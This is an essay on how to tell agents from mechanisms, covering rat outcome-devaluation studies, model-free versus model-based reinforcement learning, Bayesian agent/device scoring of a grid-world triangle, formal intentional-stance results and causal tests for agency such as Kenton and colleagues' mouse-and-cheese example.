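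Nelson (2006) explains in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* why the test must be run without food. If the lever still delivered the spoiled food, the food would punish each press, and even a rat with no expectations would gradually stop pressing. Without food, the rat has to rely on what it already knows.

Psychologists call lever pressing "goal-directed" if it depends in this way on what the animal expects and currently wants. They call it a habit if the lever or the chamber triggers it without any expectation of the result. Past rewards may have strengthened the habit, but it contains no information about what they were, so spoiling the food doesn't change the habit.

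The experiment also helps meet Ramsey's demand that a representation do more than relay a cause. An internal state that represents the food as the result of pressing explains why falling ill elsewhere makes the rat press the lever less, which a chain of causes from the sight of the lever to the press would not explain.

### What long training does

Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity can disappear with practice. He rewarded rats with food for every press until one group had earned 100 rewards and another 500. He then used lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to give half of each group an aversion to the food. In a test without food, the aversion reduced pressing in the 100-reward group but made little difference in the 500-reward group. When the lever delivered food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups, so long training had not prevented the aversion.

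The number of presses may not explain why rats keep pressing. In another of Adams's experiments, some rats got most of their food free, with the lever withdrawn, and pressed no more than a briefly trained group. They too kept pressing after he had spoiled the food. The rule for earning food also matters. Nelson describes a 1983 study in which rats stayed sensitive to the food's value if food depended on the number of presses, but not if it depended on the time since the last reward. Under the time-based rule, pressing faster brings little or no extra food, so a rat may see less connection between pressing and food.

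Another test changes the effect of pressing but not the value of the food. Rats with moderate training pressed less when pressing began to delay a sugar solution, while rats with long training carried on. Formal tests for agents also check whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

Brain studies suggest that the two ways of pressing have different causes. Damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, left rats sensitive to whether their food had been spoiled, even after training that normally produces habits. Damage to the rear of the inner part had the opposite effect. Inactivating a region of the frontal cortex in rats with long training made their pressing goal-directed again. Nelson concludes that these rats still knew what pressing brings, but that something had been suppressing this knowledge.

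If so, a hungry rat with long training resembles Davidson's walker, who wants exercise but walks only because her car has broken down. The rat wants food and knows that pressing brings it, but it presses out of habit. Before the food is spoiled, its behaviour may look just like that of a rat that presses to get food, and an observer who only counted presses would miss the real difference between them.

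### Doubts about habits

It is less clear that long training reliably produces habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many experiments of this type have failed to produce them, including one in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. Dickinson and colleagues have suggested that an animal with several actions available keeps noticing which action leads to which outcome, whereas an animal that presses one lever at a steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press.

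Even a single response can stay sensitive to the current value of its reward for a very long time. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats given alcohol before a test pressed less on the lever that had earned them alcohol, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became more sensitive with training and others less. The result doesn't directly contradict Adams, because these rats had to make a certain number of presses for each reward, and that requirement tends to preserve sensitivity. Nelson found that habits appeared as rats settled into a steady rate of pressing, and that changing the schedule or the size of the reward could make the rats sensitive again.

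The evidence in people is weaker still. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five attempts to create habits by extended training, including two that used a task that had seemed to work before. People sometimes went on responding for outcomes that had lost their value, but longer training didn't make them do it more.

Animals can also keep pressing because they still want the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when they have not reduced the value of the outcome enough. Someone who has eaten plenty of crisps but would still like a few more has a good reason to keep pressing. The test therefore gives clearer evidence when pressing falls. If it falls at once, and the experimenters have controlled for general effects of illness, we have good evidence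 that the animal was acting on an expected result. If it doesn't fall, we need to check that the animal had stopped wanting the food.

### Looking ahead and looking up

Computer scientists make a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards what to do in each situation, or state. "Model-free" programs learn without a model of how their actions change their surroundings. A common method, Q-learning, stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each action, the program moves that number toward

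R + γ Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new state, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the rat experiment with a program that gets a reward of 1 if it presses a lever and then goes to the food tray. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and each trial ends with the food, the stored value of going to the tray after a press will become 1. The stored value of pressing will become 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although the press itself never earns a reward.

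Now suppose poison makes the food worth −1, and the program learns this away from the lever. A Q-learner keeps pressing because its stored value for pressing is still 0.9, and that number changes only when it presses. A "model-based" program stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, then uses these to calculate the value of each action when it has to choose. After updating the value of the food to −1, it calculates that pressing and then eating is worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, so it has no reason to press. Looking up a stored value is faster than calculating a new one, but the stored value may be out of date.

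A Q-learner's stored value records how much reward to expect, so it isn't quite a habit in the older sense. Spoiling the food has no immediate effect on it, though, because the value doesn't specify what the reward will be.

### Butlin's argument

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that both programs are agents, not only the model-based one. He starts from Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something in its surroundings. For example, a bird may learn to peck at red pellets. Butlin thinks this condition is too weak because it includes AlexNet, a program from 2012 that learned from labelled examples to sort images into 1,000 categories. A pattern inside AlexNet came to produce the answer "panda" because it indicates pandas, but AlexNet isn't pursuing anything.

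In training, AlexNet received the right answer for each image, and its own answers had no effect on which image came next. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to "instrumental value", meaning that it must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and work to increase some form of feedback over a series of interactions. Q-learning does this. A program that used it to play Atari video games could learn to make a move that scored nothing, because the move led to positions where it could score. A model-based learner does this more explicitly, by calculating several steps ahead.

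On Butlin's view, a program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer isn't an agent, because it has learned nothing. A program that learns from a list of right answers to copy a Q-learner's every move isn't an agent either. He accepts that agency depends on history, and that a chance duplicate of a person, such as Davidson's Swampman, would not at first be an agent.

This faces the same difficulty as the bacterium with no ancestors. The copying program could in principle end up with the same internal settings as a fully trained Q-learner, and their present workings would then not explain why only one of them was acting. Butlin replies that an account based on present reasoning has trouble separating AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning when it produces an output. That is a fair point against requiring reasoning, but it doesn't show that history separates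 them. The difference could also lie in the Atari player's present interaction with its surroundings, in which each move changes what it must respond to next.

Butlin's view and the devaluation test can give opposite answers. A planner with a ready-made model would change its behaviour as soon as the food's value changed, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. He does count the Q-learner as one, even though it would keep pressing. He sees no conflict, because he uses "goal" to mean the standard that the right sort of learning gives to a whole system, and he distinguishes having a goal in this sense from goal-directed, as opposed to habitual, behaviour. *Agency as a functional kind (2026)* takes the more demanding view that the essence of agency is the ability to model the results of one's possible actions. A pure Q-learner seems to lack that ability.

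In animals, the devaluation test is not a test of agency as such, because an animal that fails it with one action may still be able to act on an expected result at other times. Nelson mentions a man who meant to get his car out but stopped in the back porch and put on his boots and gardening jacket, as if he were going to work in the garden. He had slipped into a habit, but he was still an agent and could have corrected himself as soon as he noticed. The rat with long training also seems to still know what pressing brings.

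A system that had only stored values would be harder to classify. It could learn a long series of useful steps, and it would eventually stop pressing for spoiled food if pressing kept producing it. *E. coli* can't adjust in this way when it follows an attractant it cannot digest, so we have some reason to say that the system pursues reward. But its pressing wouldn't be caused by expecting food and wanting it. The devaluation test detects behavior that does have this cause, a more demanding form of agency that is much closer to what Davidson meant by acting for a reason.

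## A marker moving in a grid: scoring agent descriptions against mechanical ones

To find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food, an experimenter has to spoil the food. Often we can't interfere like this and can only watch. Suppose a marker on a screen moves through a maze and stops at a balloon. We might say it was trying to reach the balloon, or that it was following a rule such as "go straight until there is a wall in front, then turn". In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues show how to calculate, from the path alone, the probability that the marker is an agent.

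### Two ways to describe a path

Orseau and colleagues consider a system that takes one input and gives one output at each step. A device description gives the probability of each output directly, while an agent description derives the outputs from a utility function. Every system can be described in both ways, so they ask which kind of description makes the observed outputs more probable.

They test this on a small grid with walls, empty cells and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time.

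The device rules for the triangle depend on only two things: what is in the cell in front of it (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons) and which way it last moved. That makes 24 possible situations. There are about 280 trillion rules that name one move for each situation, and others that only make some moves likelier than the rest. Orseau and colleagues don't pick one of these rules. They take an average over all of them, which they call a mixture, and the result is simple. In any given situation,

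probability of a move = (times the triangle has made that move in that situation + 1) / (times it has been in that situation + 4).

The first time the triangle is in a situation, each move has a probability of 1/4. If it makes the same move every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, and so on.

The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon, each with probability 1/4. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues use the map to calculate the best moves from every cell. To allow for mistakes, they assume the agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly if there are several, and one of the other moves with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, they average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If a path has n moves, and each was the only best move for a certain goal, the path has probability 1/(n + 1) under that goal.

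Before looking at the path, they treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

For example, suppose a triangle that is already moving right makes 20 more moves to the right along an empty corridor. Each move is the only best move toward the red balloon and takes the triangle away from the other balloons. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of 1/4 × 1/21, or 1 in 84. The device mixture gives it 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 20/23, or 1 in 1,771. The odds are therefore about 21 to 1 in favour of "agent", a probability of about 95%. The device mixture gives the path a lower probability, even though "keep going" is a simple rule, because it also averages over many rules that the triangle did not follow.

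### The scores

The probability of any long path is tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report −ln of the probability, called the negative log likelihood. A lower score is better, and a difference of d between two scores corresponds to odds of e^d to 1. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device mixture scored 18.16 and the agent mixture 11.31. The difference is 6.85, so the odds were e^6.85, or about 940, to 1 that the triangle was an agent.

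| Path | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

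Most of these results match what we would say after watching the triangle. When it circles or follows walls, what it does next depends only on what is in front of it and how it last moved, and it ignores the balloons. (For the wall-following path, Orseau and colleagues print a difference of 17.24, although their two scores differ by 25.46. Either figure favours "device" by more than ten million to one.)

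The roundabout route is more surprising. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds for "agent" are about a hundred times higher than those for the triangle that went straight to its goal. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted moves. The path is also long, so it provides more evidence. The odds measure how confident we should be that the triangle was pursuing a balloon, not how well it pursued it.

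Neither description predicts the random path well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. "Device" is favored by 12 to 1 only because it does slightly less badly than the alternative. The calculation cannot return "neither", since Orseau and colleagues assume that one of the two mixtures explains any path.

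### A change of goal

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned toward the green one before reaching the first. An agent that wanted either balloon all along would have made many mistakes. The agent mixture scored 92.14 and the device mixture 64.49, where lower is better, so the odds were about a trillion to one in favor of the triangle being a device.

People often change their goals partway through a task, and we still treat them as agents. Orseau and colleagues therefore tried a second agent mixture, in which the goal can change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This mixture scored 30.30, and the odds that the triangle was an agent became hundreds of trillions to one.

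An agent that can change its goal at any time can follow any path, but each change adds to the score. A change to the green balloon at step 19 adds about ln 20 for the change and ln 4 for the choice of balloon, or 4.4 altogether, far less than the 62 points that the second mixture gained. A description that changed the goal at every step would do worse than a list of the moves, which adds only ln 4, or about 1.4, per move. This is why Orseau and colleagues say that a system can switch goals and still be an agent as long as it does so rarely.

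The calculation also gives the probability of each goal as the path unfolds. The early part of the path rules out the magenta balloon but doesn't show which of the others the triangle is after. The green balloon becomes nearly certain only after the triangle has turned back and entered the middle corridor. We would probably make the same guesses at about the same times.

### What the scores leave out

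A high score for "agent" doesn't show that the triangle moved as it did because it expected the balloon, since a habit could produce the same path and would get the same score. Orseau and colleagues accept this, citing, among other examples, the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play well without looking ahead, by responding directly to the position on the board. They still think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

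Kagan and colleagues object to relying on behaviour for a different reason. Circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could. If we walled the triangle into four cells, an excellent balloon-seeker and a device that moves in circles might look the same. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each would do without the walls.

The result also depends on which goals the agent mixture includes. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but the only goals in the mixture are the four balloons, so this description was not tested. We can't tell from the published score whether adding it would have changed the verdict. It might not have, because a triangle that wanted only to avoid walls could turn in several directions whenever it met one. The mixture would divide the probability among those directions, whereas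 the simple rule predicts the exact turn.

The device rules are also at a disadvantage because they use only the cell in front and the last move, while the agent descriptions use the triangle's position and a complete map. A mechanical rule that also used the triangle's position could send the triangle to the magenta balloon by the shortest route.

Even with the same information, the result depends on the priors, meaning the probabilities the observer assigns before seeing the path. In the corridor example, the device mixture spread its probability over every possible pattern of moves. Suppose we instead treat devices as we treated agents. The device then has one preferred move, equally likely to be any of the four, and departs from it with an unknown probability ε. The path's probability is now 1/4 × 1/21 for the device as well, so the odds, previously 21 to 1, become even. The prior probability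 of an agent matters too. Odds of 940 to 1 would leave an observer roughly undecided if she had thought beforehand that only one moving triangle in a thousand was an agent.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a more general prior, which covers every rule that a computer program could express. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But this creates another problem, because it limits how far the odds can favour "agent". We could write one program, an "interpreter", that takes any goal and calculates the best output at each step. If we combine it with a particular goal, the result is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, which is what a device description is. Any agent description can therefore become a device description by adding the interpreter, whose length is fixed. If the interpreter is 20 bits long, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^20,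 or about a million to one, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises slow calculations, which greatly weakens this limit because working out the best move usually takes time.

Finally, someone has to decide beforehand which thing to score. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system, which in their experiments is the triangle. But the experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. If a person steered it to the magenta balloon, odds of 940 to 1 would be good evidence that something was pursuing the balloon, but the obvious candidate would be the person, who is not in the grid, rather than the triangle.

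### Reading a machine as rational

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we already know how a system works inside. They ask, without comparing predictions, whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as the beliefs of a rational agent.

This idea comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). One of the paper's examples is a machine that counts two kinds of signal, which we can call heads and tails. We can interpret the counts as a belief about how biased a coin is. If we interpret the machine's starting state as a belief that every bias is equally likely, then its state after 7 heads and 3 tails corresponds to an 8 in 12 chance that the next toss lands heads. The interpretation is consistent because each new count corresponds to the belief that Bayes' rule requires.

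The same machine has other consistent interpretations. In one, it is certain that the coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. If it began by treating these as equally likely, then after 7 heads and 3 tails it believes, at odds of 2^(7−3) or 16 to 1, that the coin favors heads. This belief also changes as Bayes' rule requires. Both interpretations fit everything the machine does, so we can't choose between them by examining how it works. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor leave open whether something else could settle the matter, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for.

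The consistency requirement excludes some interpretations. Suppose a machine has finitely many states and, whatever signal it receives, might go from any state to any other. Then the only consistent interpretations give it the same belief in every state, so we can't say that it learns anything.

Biehl and Virgo add goals and actions. They use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are decision problems in which someone must act without seeing the full state of her surroundings and earns rewards that depend on that state and her actions. A machine can be read as solving such a problem if the beliefs we attribute to it follow Bayes' rule and its output is always the best action given those beliefs. For example, they describe a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. We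 can read the number as the probability that something hidden is in one of two states, and the outputs as the best responses to that probability. The hidden thing need not exist, and the machine never receives the rewards.

Biehl and Virgo propose using "agent" for the pair of a system and such an interpretation, so under their proposal the machine by itself isn't an agent.

### Too many readings

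*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) applies a similar test to behaviour alone. It studies as-if agents, systems whose behaviour fits a theory of rational choice, and leaves open whether a true agent needs anything more. In this theory, the observer imagines surroundings for the system and an event that counts as success. The system is rational if it makes that event as likely as possible to happen at least once. The surroundings needn't be the real ones, because they represent what the system supposedly believes.

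They find that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a goal and a set of beliefs can make a policy the only best one if and only if the policy involves no randomness. For policies without randomness, the proof resembles the one for utility functions and imagines an environment where any departure from the policy makes success impossible. Random policies don't qualify because they always have an equally good alternative. For example, if a system tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right, its policy can be a best one only if both directions are equally good, and then always going left would do just as well.

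The result covers beliefs as well as goals, and it applies equally to the triangle that follows walls and the one that reaches a balloon. McGregor and colleagues call it "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, and they mention Orseau and colleagues' method as one that would have to overcome it. Their sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says that the result calls into question whether such features can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

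Orseau and colleagues can reply that they never claimed that only agents have agent descriptions. They weight the descriptions in advance and then ask how probable the path is under them, and a goal such as "make exactly these moves" would have a tiny weight or none. This seems a good reply, but it means that the verdict depends on the weights as well as the behaviour, and we need some reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

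Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. To adapt one of McGregor and colleagues' examples, suppose a robot's goal is to ring a bell at least once. Nine times out of ten, its first move rings the bell and takes the robot to a room where a red cord would ring the bell again. Otherwise the bell stays silent and the robot ends up in an identical-looking room where only a blue cord works. The robot can't hear the bell. It should pull the blue cord, because its choice matters only if the bell hasn't rung yet. An observer who thought the robot wanted to ring the bell now would conclude that it believed it was in the less likely room.

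McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which interpretations are better than others, but they suspect the answer may involve limited resources. The absent-minded driver puzzle shows how limited memory can change which policy is best. In a simple version, the driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she turns off at each exit with probability p, she succeeds with probability (1 − p) × p, which is highest when p is 1/2, so her only optimal policy is a random one.

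Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, suggest another way to tell a serious interpretation from a trivial one. They prove that if a system keeps things within limits that an observer counts as good, the observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and revising them as new information arrives. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which keeps a door open but has only one state, so its supposed belief never changes. A detective's beliefs change as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and what she does next depends on them. Virgo and colleagues think that many systems lie between these extremes, and that the more a system's internal state and its surroundings affect each other, the less trivial the interpretation is. They have not yet turned this idea into a measure.

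### Is agency relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices we make before judging it. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions (having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, and having a goal) and count adapting in pursuit of that goal as a fourth. They then argue that applying any of these conditions requires such a choice.

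The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. If a learning program uses a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change what counts as the program's best policy.

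A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues argue that such judgments depend on which variables we include in our account of the causes, so a system may count as an agent on one choice of variables and not on another.

They point out that we could say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule this out, we need a further principle, for example that goals must be simple or that ascribing them must be useful.

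Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. A policy that gives a different output for each input adapts in the sense that its outputs vary, but it is fixed in the sense that it always responds to the same input in the same way. We had the same difficulty classifying *E. coli*.

Since an agent must meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative too. They acknowledge that they have not defined reference frames mathematically or proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

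Agency can depend on our choice of boundary, goals and priors and still be real, just as speed is real but relative to a frame. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Once we choose a boundary, a set of goals and a set of priors, the triangle's score is also such a fact. Virgo and colleagues similarly say of their own theorem that the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the interpretation, but that the patterns in a system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are a "real" property of the system.

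The comparison with speed is imperfect. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, but nobody has provided such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues' four choices also differ in kind. Including or excluding Bohr's stick determines which object we are talking about, while choosing a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful seems more like choosing a definition. If one person sets the threshold for being tall at 180 centimetres and another sets it at 190, they may disagree about who is tall, but height itself isn't relative to a frame. A realist could say that people disagree about goals and adaptation in the same way, because they use "agent" for different properties, each of which a system either has or lacks.

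Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but the existence of several options doesn't make the choice among them arbitrary. Those who base agency on self-maintenance would say that a bacterium's membrane is not an arbitrary boundary, because the bacterium builds it and would die without it. Virgo and colleagues mention this approach and suggest that one might formalise it by counting as good every state in which the system still exists. They also suggest that we could study every possible boundary, goal and interpretation together, or find a way to rank them numerically, so that perhaps the observer wouldn't need to choose.

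We can do something like this informally by changing the frame and seeing whether the verdict changes. A woman walking to a shop is an agent whether or not we count her stick as part of her, and on almost any list of goals that includes reaching the shop. The rock is an agent only if we allow goals that would make everything an agent. The triangle in the corridor falls between them, since a small change in how we weighted the device rules reduced its odds from 21:1 to 1:1. An instrumentalist can reply that we still decide which frames are reasonable according to what we find useful. But if nearly every frame that separates any agents from non-agents classifies the woman as an agent and the rock as a non-agent, it is hard to believe that the difference between them comes from the frame.

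## A simulated mouse and its cheese: a causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would charge something else if it found out that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would have stayed the same size if the pipe had been wider, and let the water past. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise methods that consider only what a system actually does, such as the scoring of the triangle's path. Someone who judged the rock only by its results might think it was trying to hold back the water.

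### The mouse on the ice

Their simplest example is a simulated mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It steps left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it was aiming for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square the rest of the time. A mouse that steps right can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. Its chance is therefore

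pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

Stepping left gives it a chance of only 0.3. But the better step depends on both p and q:

| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, stepping right | Chance of cheese, stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The mouse's step (D) affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The same diagram, D → X → U, could describe a row of three dominoes. To tell the two cases apart, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing a step.

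The experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time, without directly altering the others, and draws an arrow from it to any other mechanism that changes in response. When q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse starts stepping left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule. Lowering p to 0.25 has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the rule. These arrows run the opposite way to the ordinary ones, since the step comes before the slip and the cheese. The dominoes have no such arrows. If we change how the third domino responds to a knock, the first still falls as before.

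The mouse needs a chance to find out about each change, so the experimenter must keep the change in place over many trials and look at the mouse's rule once it has settled. We would learn nothing from moving the cheese on a single trial after the mouse has learned where it usually is. The test is therefore more lenient than spoiling a rat's food, because even a rat that presses a lever out of habit will press less once the lever starts delivering the spoiled food.

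### Finding the decision and the goal

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it presumably cares only about the cheese. To test this, the experimenter can arrange for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its own position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this diagram, so it can't be a means to anything else in it.

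A second experiment removes the effects of the mouse's step, for example by moving the mouse to a random square whatever it does. If the mouse now ignores changes in where the cheese usually is, it was adjusting its steps earlier because of their possible effects. By contrast, a signpost wired to the cheese dispenser so that it always points to the side where cheese is more likely would keep turning even if its direction affected nothing, so its direction isn't a decision.

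If an arrow between two mechanisms passes both tests, Kenton and colleagues count the variable at its start as a utility and the variable at its end as a decision. Here only the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule passes. An experimenter who didn't know which of the three variables was a decision could therefore discover that the mouse chooses its step to get cheese.

The same reasoning helps to separate what a system aims at from its side effects. One example is a program that recommends articles to maximise the number of clicks predicted by a model of its users. An earlier analysis concluded that such a program has no incentive to change its users' opinions, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model came from. If the model learned from the clicks of past users, and articles had changed those users' opinions differently, it would make different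 predictions and the program would recommend different articles. The program's influence on opinions would then help shape its policy.

### A stream that looks for soft rock

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and utilities correctly under five assumptions. Some are fairly harmless idealisations, for instance that agents always choose the best available rule and break ties consistently. Another assumption rules out cases where two agents share a utility. If a robot and a person have the same goal, the procedure treats them as one agent.

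The most important assumption here is that only decisions have mechanisms with arrows that pass both tests. Without it, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure may identify decisions where there are none. A stream seems to be such a case. Suppose water can run down either side of a slope, and each flood deepens the channel it uses if the rock there is soft. The stream will end up on whichever side has the soft rock. If the water couldn't wear the rock away, the position of the soft rock would make no difference. So the stream's course responds to its effect on the rock, much as the mouse's step responds to its effect on getting cheese, and the procedure appears to imply that the stream chooses its course in order to wear away rock.

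It would be circular to say that the assumption excludes the stream because its course is not a decision, since the test was supposed to establish what a decision is. A better reply might be that the stream adapts in only one narrow way, whereas a mouse could cope with ice, moved cheese and many other changes. That seems right, but agency then depends on how widely a system adapts, not just on whether it does.

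### A thermometer with three diagrams

The result also depends on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three: an engineer's blueprint, the thermometer that a factory makes from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out correctness instead, the blueprint is still a decision, but its goal is the thermometer.

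Each diagram makes sense because someone decided to make that kind of thermometer so that it would give correct readings. But nobody thinks a thermometer decides anything. When the diagram leaves out the person who decided, the procedure attaches the label to the nearest effect of the decision.

We must also say which variables are mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that we can describe the same mouse with or without separate mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only if we include them. The objection is telling because MacDermott and Everitt worked on both this paper and *Discovering Agents*. But *Discovering Agents* offers a way to derive the mechanisms when a situation repeats. For example, a program that plays a slot machine with several arms chooses its second arm partly based on the first payout. If we combine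 many rounds into one diagram, the lasting features of the machine become one mechanism, and the program's rule for choosing becomes another. This works for a mouse that has many trials, but it is less helpful for a system that acts only once.

### Adapting without a redesign

A thermostat on its own fails the test. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. In cold weather the thermostat will keep switching it on, and the room will get colder. But if the designers had known about the heater, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once the policy is frozen, it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, although the training process would have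 produced a different policy if the change had been present during training.

Evolved reflexes are similar. We pull our hands away from hot surfaces because heat damages skin, and if heat had been good for our ancestors' skin, we would probably have a different reflex. But if heat became harmless tomorrow, we would still pull our hands away. In later discussion of the paper, one of its authors compared such reflexes to the thermostat and suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to new surroundings without evolving again, but an ant that fights to save its queen probably wouldn't fully qualify.

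A single *E. coli* cell keeps following an attractant that it can't digest, so it fails the test on its own, at least for that behaviour. A population of such cells would pass the test over many generations, because selection would favour cells that ignored the useless chemical. The chance duplicate of the cell has no ancestors, so it has no creation process that would have made it differently. Davidson's Swampman also lacks such a process, but he would be a proper agent from his first moment because he could learn that a door was locked and try another. Proper agency therefore depends on what a system can do now, not on its history.

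Calling natural selection plus a reflex an agent is odder, because a thermostat's designers expect it to keep the room warm, while natural selection involves no expectations. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) starts from Kenton and colleagues' definition but adds that the system must represent how its actions lead to outcomes. The paper excludes the thermostat but includes a robotic gripper that models how its grip moves an object and corrects the grip after a failure. The extra condition would presumably also exclude natural selection and the stream.

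The line between adapting and being redesigned isn't sharp, though, and as with Bohr's stick, it depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A learning program adapts by itself during training and stops when an engineer freezes its settings. If the engineer instead puts the training procedure inside the machine, the machine as a whole will adapt.

### Scoring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a graded measure, and they started from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

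To do this, they need to know what choices a goal predicts. They don't want to assume that the system always chooses perfectly, so they consider every level of success it could have and, for each level, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single choice, this gives

P(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the system observes, d is the option it takes, E[U | d, s] is the average utility of that option, and the sum covers every option d′. The number β says how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more often. With n options, the score is

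goal-directedness = the largest value, over all β, of the average of ln P(d | s) − ln(1/n).

The average covers the choices that the system actually makes, and if it makes several choices in a row, we add up the terms.

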